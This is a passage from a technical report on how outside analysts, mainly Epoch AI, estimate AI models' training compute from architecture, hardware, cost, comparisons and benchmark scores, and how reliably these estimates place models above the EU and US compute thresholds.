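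Most large new models probably still pass the old bar, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today should easily beat one from 2023. But almost everything else now passes too. Epoch AI thought o4-mini was probably below the threshold because of its small size, yet it scores about 20 points above the original GPT-4. Passing, which once suggested that a model was about as large as GPT-4, now shows little more than that it is recent and reasonably good.

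For open-weight models, this mostly means more work, because the weights reveal the model's size and developers often describe the training data. It is a bigger problem for closed models, where test scores may be the only evidence left at the second stage. If a small model with a good score is compared with older, less efficient models, it looks like a large one. To avoid this error when estimating compute, Epoch AI compared leading 2024 language models only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family, according to its *Estimation*. But it kept the 2023 yardstick for the screen.

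Raising the minimum score would not solve the problem either. If Epoch AI set it at 149.7, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a good model just below the compute threshold, it would exclude o4-mini, as intended. But it would also exclude Grok 4, which scored 147.1 and used an estimated 50 times the threshold. That estimate has the weakest confidence grade, but even if it were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would be above 10^25 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than was used for any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

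A bar that moved with the release date would be better than a fixed one. But setting it requires recent models whose compute is known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and developers of closed models publish too little to identify them. In August 2026, Epoch AI's index listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without compute figures.

### Whether Epoch AI has updated the search

Epoch AI has not published a revised procedure since mid-2025. In autumn 2026, its description still listed the same seven companies, the same three 2023 models and the same list of 33. A May 2026 copy of its documentation *Changelog* had no entries after July 2025 and none about this search. The newest studies in its *Data Insights* that autumn did not update the count either. Its staff may have changed how they work without documenting it, but outsiders could not check.

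The database grew from just over 3,000 models in September 2025 to 3,545 in June 2026. Filtering it for entries above 10^25 FLOP gives a more current list than the published one. But the filter finds only models with a compute figure, so it would miss any closed model that Epoch AI has found but not estimated.

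## Estimates from architecture, hardware, cost and developers' statements

Epoch AI estimates a candidate's training compute from what the developer has published, along with press reports and executives' remarks. Occasionally a developer gives the number, as Inflection AI did when it announced that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP. The table sorts the 33 models on the mid-2025 list by the main evidence behind each entry.

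| Main evidence | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | Inflection-2 | 1 |
| Architecture and amount of data | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra, GLM-4 (0116), Doubao-pro, Aramco Metabrain | 7 |
| Hardware and training time | GPT-4, Grok-3 | 2 |
| Training cost | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 |
| Comparison with other models | Inflection-2.5, Grok-2, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 4 |
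| Test scores | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 7 |
| A mixture of these | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 | 2 |
| No figure | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 8 |

### Architecture

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. It then runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the formula:

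training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because Meta published both inputs and the total. Six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's figure. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included it and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more. The difference is small because Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and very long ones for only about 5 per cent.

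Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models depend on the number of active parameters, those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. Counting all of them would raise its estimated training compute from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. An outsider who knows a closed model's total size but not its design could make this mistake.

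The formula adds little error, so an estimate is about as accurate as its inputs. For closed models, the parameter count is usually the less certain input. Zhipu AI disclosed that it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but did not disclose their parameter counts. According to Epoch AI's public table *Compute-intensive models*, the estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4 (0116) uses a guess of 200 billion parameters that someone posted online without a source. If the model had fewer than about 167 billion parameters, the estimate would fall below 10^25 FLOP.

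The entry for ByteDance's Doubao-pro has even weaker support. The parameter count of 500 billion comes from an online post about models then in training, and the token count of 8.35 trillion comes from a report that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used roughly a tenth of it. These inputs give an estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is graded "high-precision" in the mid-2025 list, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, but "speculative" in the table. Epoch AI expects its "confident" entries to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The lower grade is easier to defend because neither input came from ByteDance's technical documentation.

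The inputs for Aramco's model came from a trade-press article that reported 250 billion parameters and "seven trillion data points". The estimate of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP treats each data point as one token. That is the natural reading for a language model, but the article does not confirm it, and a slightly lower token count would put the model below the threshold.

### Hardware and training time

If the developer has said more about its computers than its model, an outsider can multiply four other quantities:

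training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training calculations reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed, which depends on the number format. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. An outsider who does not know the format may therefore misestimate the peak speed by a factor of two.

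*Compute-intensive models* estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The estimate combines the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s with xAI's statements that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much as Grok-2. The cluster would need about 136 days to perform that many operations at 40 per cent utilisation, 109 days at 50 per cent and 181 days at 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues give two to four months as the usual length of a leading training run, so Epoch AI's figure implies a fairly long or very efficient one.

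The statements by xAI lead to a similar total. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 2.96 × 10^25, and 15 times that is 4.4 × 10^26. This is not an independent check, because Epoch AI also used the comparison with Grok-3 to estimate Grok-2. The weakest inputs here are training time, utilisation and the assumption that xAI used the whole cluster throughout. None of them seriously changes the conclusion that the model is above the American threshold, because even at 30 per cent utilisation the full cluster would pass 10^26 in 39 days.

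When a developer does not disclose training time, the assumed duration can determine whether an estimate exceeds a threshold. Reka AI disclosed that it had used up to about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 older A100s at a time, but not how long it trained its largest model, Reka Core. Epoch AI assumed two months at 50 per cent utilisation and estimated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A third month would bring the total to about 1.3 × 10^25.

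The most important hardware estimate is the one for GPT-4, because so many others refer to it. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations relies on secondhand reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that training used about 25,000 A100s. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit format, so the total implies utilisation of about a third. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so its lower end is below the European threshold, although almost everyone treats GPT-4 as above it.

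Hardware and architecture estimates can disagree when both are possible. Meta reported 7 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 70B, which gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was 40 per cent. The architecture formula gives 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider with only the chip-hours would have put the model almost exactly at the threshold.

Epoch AI prefers the architecture method when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually needs an assumption about utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, because it works for any training technique and does not require a provider to reveal its model's design. A provider also knows its own utilisation, so it largely avoids the main weakness of outside hardware estimates.

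Outsiders can sometimes learn about hardware even when a developer discloses nothing. To estimate what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third-party estimate. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that training took 90 to 165 days. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

Epoch AI used these inputs to calculate a cost, but they also imply an amount of compute. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit format, the smallest cluster running for the shortest time gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest running for the longest time gives 5.6 × 10^26. The mid-2025 list uses test scores to estimate GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Even the smallest cluster running for the shortest time would match that figure at about 21 per cent utilisation. The hardware estimates are therefore above the American threshold,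 while the test-score estimate is below it. The hardware evidence seems stronger, since compute depends directly on the number of chips and days, but it relies on OpenAI having used most of that cluster for this one run.

### Training cost

Training cost is less informative than chip counts, but executives mention it more often. Converting it to FLOP takes one extra step:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

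The database entry for Mistral Large bases its estimate of training compute on a newspaper report that Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training. The price of €1.90 per H100-hour comes from a social media post by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who assumed that Mistral had rented its chips from the French cloud provider Scaleway. At that price, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours. At 989 trillion operations per second and 30 per cent utilisation, these hours yield 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP.

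The estimate would fall below 10^25 if Mistral had spent under €17.8 million, paid more than €2.14 per hour, or achieved less than 27 per cent utilisation. The spending figure is the weakest input, because the estimate treats "less than €20 million", an upper limit, as the amount spent. But 30 per cent is at the bottom of the normal range for utilisation. At 40 per cent the total would be 1.5 × 10^25, so the errors could partly cancel out.

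Vaguer statements produce ranges. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converted into 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. One plausible set of assumptions gives nearly the same range:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30 million | $80 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| H100-hours | 10 million | 53 million |
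| Utilisation (16-bit format) | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The prices are the low and high values that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. The high estimate is almost 9 times the low one. The wording of the statement accounts for a factor of about 2.7, the price for a factor of 2, and utilisation for about 1.7. If Anthropic disclosed the exact sum, price and utilisation would still leave a range of more than a factor of three.

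The single figure on the list, 3.4 × 10^25, is close to the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range. The geometric mean is a reasonable midpoint when errors multiply, but it adds no information to the range. A reader who sees only that figure could easily think the estimate is more precise than it is.

An outsider also has to guess whether a developer's stated cost covers only the final training run. If it includes failed attempts, staff and data, the compute estimate would be too high. If the developer used its own chips, or rented them cheaply under a long contract, the same money could have bought more compute than the market price implies.

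### Comparisons with another model

Developers sometimes describe a model's compute as a multiple or percentage of another model's. The estimate is then the stated ratio times the other model's compute, so any error in the other model's figure carries over proportionally. If GPT-4 took twice the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates, then a model with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute also took twice as much as estimated.

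Inflection AI announced that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 from the ends of the estimate's 90 per cent interval. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 10^25 FLOP, because Inflection-2 had reportedly used that much and the newer model performed better.

The ratio also depends on how much training compute Inflection AI believed GPT-4 had used. *Compute-intensive models* notes that the company may have had a different number in mind. If that number was 2.5 × 10^25, then 40 per cent of it is exactly 10^25 and the two statements are consistent. An outsider who multiplies Inflection AI's ratio by Epoch AI's estimate may be combining two different estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

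An error in one estimate can carry over into others based on it. Epoch AI estimated Grok-2 at 2.96 × 10^25, partly because xAI had said it used more compute than GPT-4. It then estimated Grok-1.5 at 9.3 × 10^24 by taking the geometric mean of Grok-1 (2.9 × 10^24) and Grok-2. Because of the geometric mean, doubling the Grok-2 estimate would raise the Grok-1.5 estimate by only about 40 per cent. But that would bring it to 1.3 × 10^25 and add another model to the count, without any new information about Grok-1.5 itself.

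The estimate for Claude Opus 4 depends on a longer chain of inferences. Epoch AI believed that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken about 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4. It thought that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model, and that Opus 4, being larger, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The list gives 1.5 × 10^26 and grades the estimate speculative. That figure is above the American threshold of 10^26, but the low end of the range is half the threshold.

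The estimate for Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25, also depends partly on how much Mistral was likely to have scaled up from Mistral Large, and therefore on the €20 million figure. Because the estimates are linked, their errors do not average out in a count. If the GPT-4 estimate is too low, those for several other models probably are too.

### Models with no figure

Epoch AI gave no compute figure for eight of the 33 models but judged that they were probably above 10^25. In each case it compared the model with one it already had a figure for, and added that the developer had enough hardware for a run of that size.

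| Models | Comparison | Compute of the comparison model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Outperforms GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, from test scores |
| o1 and o3 | Probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25, from test scores |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25, from test scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25, from test scores |
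| Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 | Outperform Meta's Movie Gen | Slightly under 10^25, as reported |

The argument for o1 and o3 is the strongest of these. A reasoning model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, which the developer pre-trained before adding reasoning. If the base model is above the threshold, the reasoning model must be too, however little compute the extra training took. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training used 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute.

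The uncertainty is therefore about the base model's training compute. The same spending estimate is based on the assumption that OpenAI built its larger reasoning models on GPT-4o, and it includes a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. With the extra training included, o1's total would be between 1.0 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Almost all of this range is above the threshold, but if the base model used slightly less compute than the low estimate, o1 would be below the threshold.

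The comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less secure. Epoch AI has reason to think that the base model is at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a newer model can match an older one with less compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro is only 1.6 times above the threshold, so an equally capable base model that used 40 per cent less compute would be just under 10^25. For this reason, Epoch AI did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its test scores, because better algorithms would probably have made the result too high. It still used the scores as evidence that the model belonged on the list.

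GPT-4.1 presents a similar difficulty, because a model can outperform GPT-4.5 without being larger. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had more hardware by the time it released GPT-4.1. But OpenAI did not always use its growing resources to train larger models. Transformer reports that earlier GPT releases were roughly a hundred times larger than their predecessors, and that GPT-5, released a few months after GPT-4.1, broke this pattern.

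For the video models, Epoch AI's own numbers show how uncertain the judgement is. Its estimate from spending puts Sora Turbo, a version of Sora, between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^25, so by this estimate Sora Turbo is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it, yet the list counts Sora as one full model.

The inference that a developer with large resources has trained a model above the threshold could be wrong for several reasons. The base model might be small, which a disclosed parameter count could show. The developer might have trained it on the outputs of a larger model, whose training compute the Commission's guidelines leave out. Or the developer might have used its hardware for experiments and for serving customers. Evidence about resources is much better for showing that a model is below the threshold than that it is above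 it. A company with only 1,000 H100s would need most of a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so its new model is probably below the threshold, whereas a company with 100,000 could have trained a model of almost any size.

### The closed models of 2026

The gaps in Epoch AI's August 2026 index suggest that it has largely stopped publishing compute figures for the newest closed models. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but did not give its training compute.

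This is probably partly because the 2025 methods no longer work well. Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the compute these models use while answering also raises their scores. It was also wary of using test scores for models released much later than those whose compute it knew. Both problems apply to the leading closed models of 2026, and their developers disclose too little for anyone to use the architecture formula.

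In 2026 Epoch AI launched an online tool that estimates the total computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. It bases these figures on disclosures of power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates. The totals combine research, training and serving customers, so they put an upper limit on the size of a company's models but don't show how large any one model is.

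*My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos and another closed model known as Spud at about 10^27 FLOP. The calculation assumes company-wide capacity of 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025, with about 300 megawatts used for one training run. That is enough power for some 200,000 H100s, which could perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit format. Three months at 40 per cent utilisation gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

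The share of capacity and the number format are both guesses. With 16-bit numbers, the same H100s would perform half as many operations. But the total is about 13 times the American threshold and 130 times the European one, so such a model would exceed both even if the estimate were ten times too high. This kind of estimate is much less useful for smaller closed models released alongside the flagships. A developer with the same gigawatts could have trained one of them with 5 × 10^24 FLOP or with 5 × 10^25, and outsiders could not tell which from public information about its total capacity.

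## Estimates from benchmark scores

For seven closed models on its mid-2025 list, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little evidence of training compute other than benchmark scores. It estimated their compute by benchmark imputation, which compares a model's scores with those of models whose compute is known.

The method assumes that scores rise with compute in a regular way. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 11 model architectures at 36 sizes and found that overall performance on two broad sets of tests rose fairly smoothly with compute, along an S-shaped curve. The curve starts out flat because a model scores close to what guessing would give when a test is far too hard for it. In the middle, the score rises steadily with capability. Once the model is far too good for the test, its score stays at or near 100 per cent,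 as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains.

### How the method works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose reference models with known training compute, and keep only those at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.
2. Collect scores on many benchmarks for the reference models and for the models under study.
3. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) relating score to training compute.
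4. Find the point on each curve that matches the score of the model under study, and read off the compute.
5. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks, so that one odd test cannot dominate.

Epoch AI thought that closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were probably more efficient than Llama 3, meaning that they scored higher for a given amount of compute. It therefore fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept only reference models that scored above it. Including an older model such as the original GPT-4 would inflate the estimates. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA test, while Llama 3.1 70B got 45 per cent with well under half the compute.

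Epoch AI also warns against using imputed compute figures in later studies of how scores relate to compute. Because the figures are estimated from the scores, such a study would partly reproduce the relationship used to estimate them.

### A reading for GPT-4o

Epoch AI's table has enough data for a simplified version of the calculation. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 per cent with about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51 per cent with 3.8 × 10^25. GPT-4o scored 49 per cent, two thirds of the way from 45 to 51. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost straight, so the implied compute lies two thirds of the way between the two models on a logarithmic scale:

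7.9 × 10^24 × (3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 7.9 × 10^24)^(2/3) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The two Llama models scored 39 and 45 per cent on MATH Level 5, hard problems from the MATH test, and GPT-4o scored 48. Extending the line through the two Llama models to GPT-4o's score gives about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the first estimate. Epoch AI's published estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the median over all the benchmarks it had.

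Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are sensitive to small score differences because scores change slowly with compute. Above 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. The slope between the two Llama models is even shallower, with each point corresponding to a factor of 1.3 in compute. The table gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points for GPT-4o's score, and a change of that size would double or halve the compute estimate.

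### The leave-one-out test

Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute from the reference set, one model or one family at a time, and estimating their compute as if it were secret. The table shows the results. The last three rows come from a single run that excluded the whole Llama 3 family. The source lists these models only by compute, so the model sizes in the table are inferred from those figures.

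| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error | Right side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Yes |
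| Llama 3 8B, with family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B, with family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 405B, with family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Yes |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls such estimates "fairly speculative" but still useful. That seems fair, since they usually get the order of magnitude right, which is enough for many purposes.

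The method put Qwen-2.5 72B and the 70B Llama model, the two held-out models closest to the threshold, above 10^25 FLOP when both were below it. Its estimate for the Llama model, 2.0 × 10^25, is higher than the figures Epoch AI published for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 1.6 × 10^25. A closed model with the same compute and scores as that Llama model would have been wrongly listed as above the threshold.

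The method put both results that were truly above the threshold on the correct side, but both are for the same model, Llama 3 405B, whose compute is almost four times the threshold. The test includes no model between 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25, where six of the seven imputed closed models are estimated to lie, so it provides almost no evidence about how often the method would miss a model slightly over the threshold.

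Seven results are too few to give a reliable error rate. Two mistakes among the five results below the threshold give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 85 per cent for the true error rate. That interval assumes the five results are independent, but two of them come from the same run. The held-out models all have open weights and come from only three developers, so the test cannot show whether the curves also hold for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The test also includes no model near 10^26, so any estimate around the American threshold extrapolates beyond the tested range.

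Even the "true" values are partly estimates. If Epoch AI had used its estimate from chip-hours for the 70B Llama model, 9.8 × 10^24, the model would be almost at the threshold and the benchmark estimate would be too high by only a factor of two.

### How far models differ at the same compute

An estimate from a single benchmark score can be too high or too low. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and DeepSeek-V2 both scored 42 per cent on GPQA Diamond, although Nemotron used 18 times as much compute. On the Llama line from the GPT-4o example, that score corresponds to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3.6 times DeepSeek-V2's compute and a fifth of Nemotron's. Nemotron used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but this estimate would put it below the European threshold.

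The choice of reference version can also affect the estimate. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 38 per cent in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same compute figure in the table, scored 45 per cent three months later. The first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored 45 per cent. Its estimated compute is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, under the threshold, if Llama 3.1 70B is the reference, but 1.8 × 10^25 if Llama 3 70B marks the lower end of the line instead. Using many benchmarks should reduce this kind of error, but not if the later Llama is better across most of them.

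A much larger sample puts a number on the spread. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this relationship to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

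The period effect captures methods that the whole field learned over time, and the developer effect captures what a particular company does better or worse than others. The remainder is specific to each model. When an outsider estimates a model's compute from this curve, the remainder becomes error in the estimate, even if the developer and date have been allowed for correctly. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, about one estimate in five would be too high or too low by more than a factor of six. On MATH Level 5, the gap between those percentiles is 186 times.

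This is worse than Epoch AI's average error of 2.2. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because the 41-fold gap comes from a single test and includes small and specialised models, while Epoch AI combines many tests and excludes inefficient reference models. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, against 32 per cent of the variation across all models, which suggests imputation works better for the flagship models that regulators care about most. However, their top model in the latest period is GPT-4.5, and its compute figure must be an estimate because OpenAI has published neither its parameter count nor its token count. If that estimate relied on test scores, the result would be partly circular.

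### Reasoning models

Epoch AI did not impute the compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because part of a reasoning model's score comes from compute used while answering. Estimates for these models from a curve fitted to models that answer directly are far too high, because the method assumes that the whole score comes from training.

On the same Llama line, o1-preview's 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond would imply more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, that is at least 80 times the top of the range implied by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending. The smaller o1-mini scored 61 per cent, which would imply about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American threshold. Epoch AI believes o1-mini is probably below even the European threshold.

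The problem now affects most leading models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and the speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

A separate curve for reasoning models might help, but the ones with well-supported compute figures, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, are below 10^25 FLOP, so the curve would have to extend past its data to reach the threshold. A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to think. The index lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "64k thinking" and several OpenAI models at "high" effort, and a different setting would change a model's score and therefore its estimated training compute.

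### Models released later

Epoch AI also chose not to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better algorithms would probably have inflated the estimate. It applied this caution inconsistently, imputing 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which its index dates to 27 February 2025, three weeks after Gemini 2.0 Pro.

How quickly the curves go out of date depends on what one measures. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching the same MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in the last part of their sample than in the first, about a year and a half earlier, or roughly 3.5 times less each year. At that rate, a model that used 10^25 FLOP would appear to have used 3.5 × 10^25 when compared with reference models a year older. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, found a much faster fall of about 44 times a year in a rerun that excluded some questionable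 data points. The gap is less surprising given that the post follows the most efficient models at each level of capability, while Mertens and colleagues' regression follows the average. A closed flagship is probably nearer the average, but a small model released alongside it may not be.

A model's score can rise after release without a new pre-training run. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45 per cent on GPQA Diamond in its February 2024 version and 58 per cent in its September version. On the Llama line, those 13 points correspond to a thirtyfold increase in compute. Google may have changed more than the post-training, but an update under the same name is very unlikely to have taken thirty times the compute of the original.

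Distillation has a similar effect, because the smaller model can score well with little training of its own. Google has described Gemini 1.5 Flash as distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Flash's September 2024 version matched GPT-4o's score of 49 per cent. Epoch AI treats the larger model's training as implicitly part of Flash's compute, but the Commission's guidelines let providers leave it out. Imputation could therefore place a distilled model above the threshold even though its legal total is far below it.

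Saturated tests are the main exception to this upward bias. The curve is almost flat near 100 per cent, so a tiny difference in score implies an enormous difference in compute. Two models of very different sizes can score the same, and a very large model may look smaller than it is. This may have happened with GPT-4.5, whose imputed compute is about half the lowest estimate from the hardware evidence at normal utilisation. GPT-4.5 may also have used its compute inefficiently.

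### Inferring size from what a model remembers

Research in 2026 has looked for aspects of a model's performance that better algorithms do not improve. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that recall of obscure facts is one. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it cannot work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store the answer in its parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used 93 open-weight models to relate the share of correct answers to parameter count.

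The results support the concern about ordinary benchmarks. At a fixed number of parameters, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a year of these gains would look like a hundredfold increase in compute. Part of the rise does come from more compute, since newer models train on more data per parameter (Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 70B and 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B). On Li's questions, the monthly change was too small to distinguish from zero.

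In a leave-one-out test on the 93 models, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three. This test is much better than one with seven results. But the estimates are of parameter counts. To estimate compute, an outsider also needs the number of training tokens and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the share of parameters active at a time. Li found that scores on the questions track total parameters better than active ones.

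The compute estimate for GPT-4.1, for which Epoch AI gave no figure, depends heavily on the share of parameters assumed to be active. Li estimates the model's size at about 2.2 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. If OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, the architecture formula gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP with all parameters active and 1.1 × 10^25 with the same active share as DeepSeek-V3. Both figures exceed the European threshold, the second only barely, but only the first exceeds the American one. Including the uncertainty about size widens the range to between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

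Another weakness is that refusing to answer scores the same as not knowing the answer, so the estimates are only lower bounds for models that refuse often. Li's figure for Claude Opus drops from about 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. An outside check of an earlier version of Li's work also found that penalising wrong answers strongly affected the estimates for leading models, and Li has since dropped the penalty.

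*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives a conservative minimum for a model's size from how accurately the model predicts the next word of scripture, classic literature and other texts that nearly every developer's training data contains. A high minimum is evidence that a model is large, but a low one doesn't show that it is small. The method could therefore help to add models to a count but not to remove them.

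Li's questions may also help show which releases share a base model. Independently trained models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share weights. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was always below 10 per cent, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained each version separately. In that case, a tracker that counts training runs would list several models even though the names suggest one. Li treats these findings as suggestive because each comparison rests on only 11 to 48 questions and the test cannot distinguish a new training run from a heavily altered older model.

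## How models close to a threshold are classified

Epoch AI sorted its mid-2025 candidates into two lists. The first has 33 models it judged to be above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the second has 22 that it believed were below but could not confidently rule out. The published total includes every model on the first list and none on the second, even where an estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

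### The two lists

Epoch AI gave each of the 33 models a confidence grade.

| Grade | Models | Figure within a factor of two of 10^25 | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
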